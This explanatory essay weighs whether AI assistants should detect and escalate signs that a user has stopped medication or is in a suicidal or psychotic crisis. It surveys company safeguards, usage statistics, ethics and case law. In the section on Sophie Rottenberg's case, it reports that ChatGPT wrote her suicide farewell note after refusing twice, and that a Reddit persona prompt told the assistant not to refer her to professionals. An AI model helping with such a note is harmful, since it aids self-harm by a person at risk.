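# Should AI assistants detect and act on signs that a user has stopped treatment or is in a mental health crisis?

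## What an assistant can notice and what it can do about it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini converse in ordinary language, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. People who talk with an assistant every day will sometimes reveal, directly or gradually, that they have stopped a treatment or are becoming dangerously unwell. Doctors, therapists and public health officers have long argued about what to do with such knowledge. An assistant is not a clinician, but it may receive more information about a person's week than any clinician does, and a company decides what happens to that information.

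Two invented users show what an assistant might notice. Ruth was prescribed an antipsychotic, a medicine that reduces hallucinations and delusions. While asking for a meal plan, she mentions that she stopped taking it two weeks ago because it made her sleepy and she had gained weight. Colin never mentions a diagnosis or a drug, and none of his messages would alarm anyone on its own. But over six weeks, his messages about a job search get shorter and arrive later at night, he drops the plans he used to talk about, and he starts to write that nothing is going to change.

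### Nonadherence, crisis and capacity

Ruth's behavior is an example of nonadherence, which means not taking a treatment as agreed with the prescriber. Hers is intentional because she weighed the side effects and made a choice. Nonadherence is unintentional when a person forgets doses, can't afford them or has misunderstood the instructions. Different causes need different remedies. A reminder helps someone who forgets but irritates someone who has decided not to take the medication. Neither a reminder nor a lecture will help someone who can't afford it.

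Colin may be heading for a mental health crisis, a state in which a person may soon come to serious harm. Crises include suicidal intent; psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality; and mania, a stretch of abnormally high energy and little sleep in which people can do themselves lasting damage. Ruth is not in crisis when she writes, but stopping an antipsychotic raises the risk of relapse, which may come months after her message about the tablets, when the conversation has moved on.

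Whether Ruth's decision should stand depends partly on her decision-making capacity, meaning her ability to make this particular choice at this time. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities, and clinicians still use their scheme. The patient must be able to communicate a choice and keep to it long enough for anyone to act on it. They must understand the relevant facts, such as what the drug does and what usually happens without it. They must also appreciate that those facts apply to them, and be able to use the facts to compare the options in light of what they want. A diagnosis doesn't determine whether someone has capacity. Many people with schizophrenia have the capacity to refuse a drug, and a person's capacity can change within days.

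Suppose Ruth writes that she knows the voices could come back and would rather take that chance than sleep fourteen hours a day. That gives no reason to doubt any of the four abilities. If she instead writes that she was never ill and that the tablets were a way of tracking her, she may understand what the leaflet says but fail to appreciate that it concerns her. A clinician would find out by asking her and watching how she answers. An assistant can ask too, but it usually sees only her text.

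### The signals

A direct statement is the clearest signal, and assistants already routinely receive statements like Ruth's. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page for the feature that links ChatGPT to a user's health data, gives "I'm no longer taking [medication]. Update my current medications" as a sample request.

Colin's signal is a change across conversations, which is harder to catch because each conversation looks harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier exchanges that a separate model writes. The notes are kept for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests, which spread the warning signs over several conversations, the changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases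 by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it would apply to Colin's six weeks if his hopelessness turned toward suicide, but not to a remark about stopped tablets.

An assistant can also receive health information that the user never types. By the end of November 2026, a ChatGPT user in the United States could connect Apple Health or Health Connect (the stores in which iPhones and Android phones keep health data), the patient portals of supported hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical, and Function Health, which arranges lab tests. Data from wearables such as Oura rings and Garmin watches reaches ChatGPT through the phone. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported in January that paying subscribers in the United States could connect Claude to Function Health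 and to HealthEx, a service that links it to a person's medical records, and that test versions of connections to Apple Health and Health Connect would follow. The functions on Anthropic's *HealthEx* page include fetching a user's medications, conditions, lab results and care plan.

These sources are limited evidence of whether a user is taking their medicine. A medication list records what somebody prescribed, and OpenAI warns users that a drug may stay on the list after they stop taking it. Ruth's records would probably show her as still on her tablets, so her own passing remark would be better evidence. A late refill is a stronger clue than the list, but OpenAI's list of sources includes no pharmacy, so ChatGPT would learn of one only if it appeared in a hospital record or the user mentioned it. Wearables are more useful for detecting a crisis than for detecting missed medication, though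 their data can be ambiguous. Several nights of little sleep in a row can come before mania, but an upcoming exam or a new baby can also cause them.

An assistant can also offer information without being asked. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may offer "proactive updates" when new medical records arrive or when a new trend appears in the phone's health data. These updates go only to the user. OpenAI's descriptions suggest that permissions have also loosened. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected data in a reply. By November, the default was a setting called "Allow low-risk actions", and a user who wants a prompt every time has to select that option.

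### A ladder of responses

The possible responses are listed here in order of how far the information travels. The assistant can say nothing, ask the user about what it noticed, or offer a helpline. The company can also pass the conversation to a human reviewer, tell a contact the user has chosen, tell a clinician, or call emergency services. The last four are escalation, meaning they take what the assistant has noticed beyond the conversation.

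**Saying nothing.** If Ruth asks ChatGPT to take the antipsychotic off her list, it saves the change and confirms it. This changes only her profile inside ChatGPT. OpenAI states no rule that the assistant must ask why she stopped or whether her doctor knows, so whether it asks depends on how the model handles the conversation.

**Asking the user.** Companies work on this mainly through training. In late 2025, Anthropic tested how its models handled long conversations about suicide and self-harm, including whether they asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of the scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Both models are now old, and the remaining failures show that even this gentle step takes some skill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes similar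 training, with closer attention to indirect signs of risk. In its sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT asks whether they would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

**Offering a helpline** is the industry's standard response for adults. ChatGPT shows crisis lines for the user's country. On Claude's consumer service, a small separate model called a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* adds that the banner can link to the site of Koko, a nonprofit, where the user can write a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a bad moment. Users can dismiss the banner without any effect on their account, and Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko. In April 2026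 Google gave Gemini a "one-touch" card for suspected suicide or self-harm crises. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the card lets the user call, chat, text or visit a hotline's website, and that it stays on screen as the conversation continues once the user has engaged with it. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a milder "Help is available" panel for conversations in which a user may need mental health information. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced a pop-up pointing to the US suicide lifeline in October 2024.

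A helpline offer does little harm when it is mistaken, and companies show it readily. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the helpline banner appears even for fiction centred on suicide and for users asking how to help somebody else. But the user may ignore it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona, and her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care. One death can't establish how often a suggestion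 fails, but it shows that a user may tell an assistant things that nobody else in their life knows.

**Sending the conversation to a human reviewer.** OpenAI does this in a few defined situations. If an adult has set up a trusted contact, trained staff may read a conversation that the automated system has flagged for suicide risk. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the user will be notified before the conversation goes to staff. Staff also review flagged conversations of teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and of users who seem to be planning violence. Under Anthropic's protocol, a flag from the classifier triggers the banner instead. Anthropic has separate internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from a user or a third party, but it does not publish what those procedures lead to. Meta, which owns Instagram and the assistant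 Meta AI, reviews a teenager's flagged conversation before it alerts a parent.

**Telling a chosen contact.** Adults can opt in to OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which lets the company send a short notice, without any transcript, to one person the user has named. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that once a parent and a teenager link accounts, alerts are on by default. OpenAI alerts the parent if reviewers find signs of a serious self-harm concern, or if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The parent cannot read the conversations. Either of them can unlink the accounts, but the parent is told if the teenager does. The alerts end when the account becomes an adult account at 18.

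In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests possible suicide or self-harm (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and were due in the rest of the world by the end of the year. Good Morning America reported that parents also receive guidance on how to talk about the subject. Both companies' schemes require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked, so they don't cover teenagers without a linked account. Anthropic instead requires users of Claude's consumer service to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s.

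**Telling a clinician.** ChatGPT can read from a hospital portal but cannot write to it, and the functions Anthropic lists for HealthEx only fetch or search records. A user can still direct an assistant to send information through another connected service, but then the user, not the assistant, decides whether to tell the clinician. OpenAI describes checks that such sharing matches what the user asked for.

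**Calling emergency services.** For adults, OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources and encouraging the user to seek help. An earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Teenagers may be an exception. *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) said the company was still working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. OpenAI's current help page on parental controls describes alerts to parents but does not mention contacting emergency services.

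Two of Anthropic's policies allow it to disclose user data when someone may be seriously harmed, but neither commits it to calling anyone. Its policy on government requests for user data requires valid legal process except in an emergency that may bring imminent physical harm or death. According to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 also lets the company share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person.

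Missed medication does not set off any of these alerts. OpenAI's notices to trusted contacts concern suicide, and its notices to parents concern self-harm and violence. Meta's notices, Anthropic's protocol and Google's hotline card concern suicide and self-harm. The alerts also miss other signs of illness. If Ruth relapses in the spring and begins to write about voices, OpenAI's training on psychosis should shape the reply she gets, but her trusted contact would not be notified unless she also talked about suicide. The same is true for a user in a manic episode who feels wonderful and is giving away their savings.

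### How many people this concerns

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users or messages twice.

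Fortune reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be 1.2 million people and 0.07% would be 560,000. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the user count above 900 million in February, and NPR used that count to calculate a figure of more than 1.35 million. NPR's figure applies the 0.15% share, measured in 2025, to a later and larger group of users, who may behave differently.

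These are also counts of conversations that contain certain signs, and an unknown fraction of the users were in immediate danger. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve, and that a system tuned to catch a useful share of the real cases will flag some harmless conversations. The post has no category for people who have stopped a treatment, so the number of users like Ruth is unknown.

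The upper rungs can handle only a limited number of cases. If a company sent each of those roughly 1.2 million people to a human reviewer, it would have about 7,000 new cases an hour, day and night. Trusted Contact requires a more serious concern than the 0.15% figure does and covers only people who have signed up. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a target of reviewing those cases in under an hour. Extending the service to everyone, or also using it when people stop their medicines, would require many more reviewers or a much stricter filter on the cases they receive.

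### Three positions

When assistants detect signs of a crisis, they currently refer adults to a helpline by default and alert a contact if the user has opted in. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, they alert the parent. They do not act on signs that a user has stopped taking medication. There are three main views on what assistants should do instead.

The protective view is that an assistant with good reason to believe a user is in serious danger should make sure someone who can help knows, whether or not the user agrees.

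One view is that the assistant may ask questions, give information and offer help, but the user decides whether anyone else is told that they have stopped a medicine or had a very bad month.

Under the advance-arrangement view, the assistant may involve other people, but only people the user named and only in response to signs the user agreed to while well enough to make both choices.

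## The case for acting to protect the user

Much of the argument for acting to protect the user rests on cases like Sophie Rottenberg's. In early November 2024 she told ChatGPT that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but that she really didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT, answering as "Harry", a therapist persona she had set up with a prompt from Reddit, urged her to reach out to someone right away. She told it that she wasn't being truthful with her therapist and didn't plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

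Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published these exchanges in the 2025 New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. Reiley asks whether Harry's makers should have programmed it to report the danger to someone who could have intervened, and defenders of the protective view say they should have.

Reiley also gives the main reason for doubt. A human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie committed against her will, and Reiley writes that Sophie may have hidden her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared this. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, she told Hepburn that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot cannot "rat them out", and that she did not know what the answer was. She distinguishes the wish to be dead, which many depressed people express, from a clear plan to die on a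 particular day, and she wants such a plan to switch the chatbot to a different mode, possibly one that brings in outside help.

It is hard to say whether a report would have saved Sophie. The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025) recounts that on December 14 she called her parents from West Virginia and told them she had been about to end her life. They drove there and brought her home, but she died seven weeks later. Her family knew in those weeks that she had been suicidal, but not that it had gone on for months. Sophie told them the crisis had passed, and they had reasons to believe her. She was volunteering at a soup kitchen, had started an acting class, and had brought them a thoughtful list of healthy things to do each day, which ChatGPT had generated.

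An alert in early November would have given her parents five or six more weeks. An alert in January might have contradicted her reassurances, which could have mattered more. But her parents would have learned far less from a notice like the ones OpenAI now sends to trusted contacts than they later learned from the log.

### Easy rescue

The simplest argument for acting is the duty of easy rescue, which holds that anyone who can prevent grave harm with little sacrifice should do so. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1997) asks students to imagine passing a shallow pond in which a child seems to be drowning. Wading in would muddy their clothes and make them miss a class, but he reports that they unanimously accept an obligation to rescue the child. Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, quoted by Giving What We Can under the same title,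 gives the general principle that we ought to prevent something bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

Applied to a user like Sophie, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who can prevent a grave harm without sacrificing anything comparable ought to do so.
2. A user has described a plan to die, and the company can alert someone who may be able to prevent it.
3. The alert sacrifices nothing comparable to a life.
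4. So the company ought to send the alert.

Few people reject the first premise. Even the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who spent much of his career defending people's freedom to take risks with their own lives, thought the law could reasonably require easy rescues.

The third premise is weaker. In Singer's example, the rescuer pays for the ruined clothes. When a company sends an alert, most of the harm falls on the user, whose secret is revealed and who may be visited by the police. Under Singer's principle, that harm counts too. A message to Sophie's mother would have done little harm compared with the chance of saving Sophie's life, but a night in a locked ward seriously harms someone who was never going to attempt suicide.

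The company also can't tell which users are in danger. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in an essay on the Blog of the APA, *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), cites an expert's conclusion that false alarms far outnumber correct ones, whichever warning sign is used. A rule for an assistant applies to everyone who shows the sign, so all the mistaken alerts count against it. This is a reason to use a narrow trigger, such as Reiley's explicit plan, and to start with the gentlest step that might work.

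Alerts are needed only if suggesting a helpline isn't enough. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, thinks it isn't, and Sophie's log supports her. The Reddit prompt included an instruction not to refer Sophie to professionals, but ChatGPT did so anyway, in a six-step plan that also included the 988 crisis line and a list of emergency contacts. Reiley told NPR that her daughter probably found the advice easy to ignore because it was "a lot of bullet points".

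Wilcox also calls OpenAI's Trusted Contact "a small step in the right direction". A user can avoid the feature by opening another account, and may become more distressed if their chosen contact declines the invitation. Wilcox would like AI companies to work with 988 so that a trained human could join the conversation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, similarly proposes direct handoffs to crisis services in an interview with Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, and says AI companies should help pay for them.

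Neither proposal amounts to reporting the user. Whiteside's coalition of clinicians and people with lived experience has urged AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", meaning ones that resemble arrest or detention. Having a counselor join the chat is the easiest kind of rescue to defend because the user can see the counselor and send them away. The protective view becomes controversial when the user sends the counselor away and still seems likely to die that night, because its defenders would then tell someone else without the user's agreement.

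### Choices made in a crisis

Soft paternalism is the usual reply to the objection that an adult's life is their own and the company has no business overruling them. It permits interference with a choice only because the choice may not be informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding informed, voluntary choices for the person's own good. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) rejects hard paternalism and accepts soft paternalism, which he thinks hardly counts as paternalism.

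Feinberg imagines a normally calm man who has been taking drugs and, in a sudden frenzy, is about to kill himself. Feinberg argues that stopping him does not block his real will, because the frenzied wish isn't really his. Feinberg also allows a brief intervention when nobody yet knows whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. He was writing about what the state may do, but the reasoning carries over to a company. A person in a suicidal crisis often isn't choosing voluntarily, so by this reasoning others may step in for at least as long as it takes to find out.

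Decent evidence supports the claim about crises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes suicidal people as often ambivalent, sometimes hoping that others will intervene and signaling that hope. Depression can also distort a person's estimates of how likely things are to improve. Whiteside compares the state to tunnel vision, in which escape from pain looks like the only solution. Sophie expressed ambivalence directly when she announced a plan and said in the same sentence that she didn't want to carry it out.

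Wrongly stopping someone is also easier to correct than wrongly standing back. A person who had made a considered decision can make it again, but if nobody stops a person who was confused, the harm cannot be undone.

Soft paternalism has restrictions, though, and a company that relied on it would have to accept them. One is on how long restraint can last. Feinberg describes a man who agrees to something dangerous while drunk and ill-informed. Others may hold him back until morning, but if he agrees again when he is sober and knows the facts, they no longer have that reason to restrain him. Feinberg also insists that a very strange choice can make us suspect that something is wrong with the person but can't serve as the proof. There must be independent signs of impairment, such as severe depression. Months of conversation might contain such signs, but they would be a poor substitute for an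 examination.

Soft paternalism therefore supports having a qualified person talk to the user much more strongly than it supports any later step. It could justify telling Sophie's therapist what she was hiding, but it could justify a forced hospital stay only if someone first had good reason to think that she was in serious danger and that gentler measures would fail.

Cholbi objects on factual grounds. He grants for the sake of argument that paternalism can justify suicide prevention, but denies that the burden of proof should fall on those who would not intervene. He says such paternalism requires that the person is likely to attempt suicide, that the measure works better than one the person would accept, and that the person's life as a whole goes better for it. He thinks many interventions fail at least one of these conditions. Forced hospitalization, for example, can make people lose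 jobs and friendships and leave them traumatized, and these losses are associated with suicidal thoughts.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an assistant should act on every sign of suicidal thinking. It is less serious if the assistant waits for a stated plan, offers help the user can accept, and only then tells one person who cares about them. Cholbi's conditions are also a stronger objection to sending the police than to texting the user's sister. Even so, anyone who defends sending the text needs evidence that it helps.

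### How long the danger lasts

The case for intervening is stronger if suicidal intent usually passes, because getting a person through a few dangerous hours may then give them decades of life rather than only delay their death. Whiteside says people in crisis do not realize that they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

In the best-known study on this point, *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden followed up people who had been stopped from ending their lives at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. He found that the large majority had not gone on to die by suicide. This is strong evidence against the belief that a person stopped in one place will simply go elsewhere.

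Seiden's study is weaker evidence that stopping people saved them. It included only people whom somebody noticed and reached in time, and they may have been more ambivalent than those nobody reached. Some may also have received treatment afterwards. Seiden could not compare them with otherwise identical people whom nobody stopped. They were also physically at the bridge, which is a much clearer sign of intent than most of what people type to an assistant.

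The risk of suicide continues after a person survives a crisis. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year follow-up of people who had attempted suicide, found that deaths by suicide continued throughout the period. The paper cites a common estimate that 10% to 15% of people who make an attempt eventually die by suicide. The large majority do not, which fits Seiden's result, but the risk is highest in the first months and years after an attempt.

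Sophie's case doesn't fit the idea of a passing crisis well. She named a date weeks ahead, survived that date and the night in West Virginia, and died in February while living with parents who were trying hard to help her. For someone like her, an alert could only have been the start of a much longer effort. The idea better fits a user who describes an urge that began that evening. Speed matters most then, and even OpenAI's target of reviewing trusted-contact cases in under an hour may be too slow.

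### What the company owes

A stranger at the pond did nothing to put the child there, but AI companies have a closer connection to their users. They invite users to confide in them, profit from it, and learn of dangers nobody else knows about. Anyone who does this owes more than a passer-by does, so AI companies can't excuse themselves by pointing out that strangers would have done nothing.

VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* draws a principle from *Tarasoff*, the 1976 California ruling on therapists whose patients threaten others. Under this principle, someone with special knowledge of a serious threat and the ability to address it may have a duty to act.

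OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted some of this responsibility. In September 2025 The Guardian quoted his estimate that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that, if a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, about 1,500 of those people were talking to it. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and it does not estimate how many of them mentioned their plans. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reports that Altman also called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities about a seriously suicidal teenager whose parents could not be reached.

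It matters what a company knows. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read Sophie's messages while she was alive, and a company that stores messages without reading them could plead ignorance. That excuse is weaker now that companies run classifiers over conversations to find messages like hers. In some cases, staff do know. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, describes OpenAI's disclosure that it had been aware of a Canadian user's concerning behavior and had suspended her account.

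The argument would be even stronger if the product had helped create the danger, as Reiley believes it did. She told NPR that without the chatbot, more of Sophie's distress would probably have shown in her relationships with real people, and Sophie might be alive. But in Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine* (2025), Reiley said that nobody can know whether Sophie would otherwise have confided in a person, and she told The Times that she does not blame AI for the death.

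Whether or not that guess is right, ChatGPT wrote the list that made Sophie look as though she was recovering. It also wrote her farewell note to her parents, after refusing twice. A request for such a note is about as clear a warning as a conversation can contain, and a company whose product writes one is involved in what happens to the user.

But a special responsibility to the user doesn't determine what the company should do. Priests and lawyers also invite confidences, and in return they largely owe confidentiality. If a company lets people believe that their conversations are private and then calls their families, it breaks the terms on which they spoke. It could state its terms in advance, as OpenAI does for trusted contacts, but then some people will stop talking, as Reiley worries.

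### When the sign is a missed dose

Ruth, who stopped her antipsychotic because of its side effects, is in less immediate danger than Sophie. A relapse may be months away or may never come, so her assistant has time to ask what happened, explain the risk and suggest that she discuss another drug or a lower dose with her prescriber. These steps impose almost no burden and may be enough, so the duty of easy rescue gives no reason to act without her knowledge. Her decision, unlike a death, can also be reversed.

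Soft paternalism gives the company even less justification for acting if Ruth understands the risk. Feinberg thinks the state may confront smokers, who accept a grave danger decades away for pleasure now, with the medical facts at every turn. But he thinks it may not forbid them to smoke, because a choice can be unreasonable and still be voluntary. He says the same of the motorcyclist who knows what a helmet is for and can't be bothered to wear one. Many people who skip their tablets are like that motorcyclist. Others forget, and since they didn't choose to miss the dose, soft paternalism permits a reminder, but not a call to their daughter if a reminder would be enough.

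Some medicines are exceptions because stopping them is itself an emergency. A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin can die within days, so the arguments about imminent danger apply almost unchanged.

The case for acting is also stronger when the illness takes away a person's insight. Suppose Ruth does believe that the tablets were a way of tracking her. Feinberg describes a close parallel, in which a pedestrian about to cross an unsafe bridge dismisses every warning as a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot. Because the pedestrian chooses to cross but not to fall, Feinberg would allow others to stop him, provided the danger is close to certain. When there is only expert opinion about a risk, he leaves people more room to act on their own mistaken beliefs. Ruth's relapse is likely rather than certain, so her false belief is a good reason for a clinician to see her soon, but not for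 sending an ambulance. Her refusal of the drug also can't count as proof that she is too ill to refuse it, so the evidence has to come from what else she writes.

Infectious disease changes the argument because it puts other people at risk. If a man with tuberculosis stops his treatment while he can still infect his family, preventing harm to them justifies interfering without any theory of paternalism, and even Feinberg's liberal accepts that reason. OpenAI probably did not write its commitment to notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others with infectious disease in mind, and the police would be the wrong people to call. A health department would be better placed to find out whether the man is still infectious, which his assistant probably can't tell just from knowing that he has stopped taking his pills.

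## The case for leaving the decision with the user

If Ruth told her doctor that she had stopped the antipsychotic, he could argue with her, offer a different drug and ask her to come back in two weeks, but he could not make her take medication. Doctors can sometimes treat mental illness against a patient's will, but only under statutes that set conditions, and a woman who is planning her meals and worrying about her weight is very unlikely to meet them. People who would leave the decision with the user see no reason why a software company should have more power over her than her doctor.

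### The right to refuse treatment

American lawyers often trace this right to *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital*, a 1914 decision of the New York Court of Appeals. Mary Schloendorff went into the hospital with stomach trouble, and her doctors found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether and told them not to operate, but a surgeon removed a tumor while she was unconscious. She developed gangrene and lost some fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon can't wait for consent. Schloendorff lost because she had sued the hospital, which the court held was not liable for its doctors' actions.

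*Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), decided by the High Court of England and Wales, is a harder test of the same right. Ms B, a 43-year-old former social worker, was paralyzed from the neck down and wanted her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. They liked and respected her and could not bring themselves to do it. The judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, ruled that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully for months. She quoted an earlier ruling that a patient's right to choose exists whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

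A spinal surgeon told the court that several of his patients had wanted to die soon after their injuries and were later grateful that doctors had ignored them. He thought Ms B could not give an informed refusal until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside the hospital, which might take two years. His argument resembles the one from the Golden Gate Bridge survivors. Butler-Sloss thought that trying rehabilitation first was probably excellent advice for most such patients, but she would not make it a condition of refusing treatment, because people often have to choose before they can experience the consequences.

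These rulings protect Ruth better than they protect someone like Sophie Rottenberg. Butler-Sloss cited an earlier judge's view that a patient who declines life-saving treatment has not committed suicide, so the right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to carry out a suicide plan without interference. The rulings also concern what doctors do to a patient's body, which texting Ruth's sister doesn't involve.

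John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that the only good reason for exercising power over an adult against their will is to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not enough. Mill was worried about social pressure as well as the law. If an assistant tells Ruth's sister that Ruth has stopped taking her tablets, the sister may ask about them every evening until Ruth gives in, and Mill would have recognized that as pressure. But he thought it proper to reason and even plead with people, so on his view an assistant may tell Ruth bluntly that her risk of relapse has gone up and urge her to see her prescriber.

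### Why people stop their medicines

Ruth's reasons for stopping are ordinary. Antipsychotics can cause weight gain, heavy sleep, restlessness and sexual problems. She feels these effects every day, while the relapse the drug is meant to prevent may never come. Other people stop because of the price. Someone who takes half the prescribed dose to make a packet last until payday has made a choice, but they need a cheaper drug or help with the bill.

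The benefit of a treatment is sometimes small. Suppose a drug cuts a person's chance of a heart attack over the next ten years from 6% to 4%. For every 50 people who take it over that time, one avoids a heart attack and the other 49 would have had the same result without it. Someone whose muscles ache on the drug may sensibly decide that the benefit isn't worth the discomfort, even if another person with the same odds sensibly keeps taking it.

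A woman who learns she is pregnant while taking valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, also has a strong reason to want to stop, because the drug can seriously harm a developing baby. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, though, so the most useful thing an assistant can do is tell her about that risk and urge her to call her doctor that day. If it told her partner about the missed doses, it might also reveal a pregnancy she had not told him about.

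A prescription allows a pharmacist to supply a drug, but with rare exceptions, such as some tuberculosis orders, it doesn't require the patient to take the drug. Doctors don't call a patient's family when the patient turns down a statin. Some people who write "I've stopped taking it" have stopped because their doctor told them to. An assistant that reported every such remark would be reporting people for a lawful choice, and sometimes for following their doctor's instructions.

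Some of these choices will rest on mistakes. A common one is to stop taking a drug because you feel well, when the drug is the reason you feel well. But an assistant can correct the mistake by explaining it to the user, without telling anyone else.

### Reading everyone to find a few

To report users in crisis, a company must first check users' conversations for signs of one. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a system must examine the conversations of roughly 670 people for each person who shows such signs.

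Hanson explains in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that to detect suicide risk an operator has to analyze conversations closely, infer the user's state of mind from context and keep sensitive data. Washington and Connecticut treat such inferences as protected health data. Yet nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws that require operators of "companion chatbots", which are built for continuing social contact, to detect suicidal expressions and refer users to crisis services. One law may therefore require a company to make an inference that another law restricts.

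Chat logs already reach people the user never meant to read them. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager was suing social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations about his father into the public record. OpenAI also disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The sale of chat data to advertisers is a less immediate risk. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't sell data to advertisers, though a company can change its policy.

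Most of the legal exposure from chat logs would exist without crisis detection, since lawyers and police have often gotten the logs from the user's own device. Detection would add a label that makes sensitive conversations easier to find. A husband's lawyer in a custody dispute might otherwise have to read through months of recipes and homework to find a bad night, but a stored flag for "possible psychosis" would lead straight to it. The flag would also be a company's guess, and it would sometimes be wrongly applied to novelists or to worried friends asking on someone else's behalf.

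Civil liberties groups have mostly fought over police access to chats. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that the government needs a warrant to read chats. It also warns that people without privacy would hold back from seeking help, but that claim needs evidence.

Guariglia's post for EFF, *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio "Distress Detection" Of Human Voices* (2026), describes how the surveillance company Flock Safety tried to make its gunshot microphones detect human distress as well. Guariglia objected that this could send armed police to every loud scene on the street, and that companies often justify a surveillance tool by the worst crimes and then use it for other purposes. A company could likewise extend a classifier built to find suicide plans so that it also detects missed tablets, drug use or pregnancy. Flock dropped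 the feature after public objections, so such expansion isn't inevitable, but the public knew about the microphones because Flock had advertised them, and a change to a classifier is much easier to miss.

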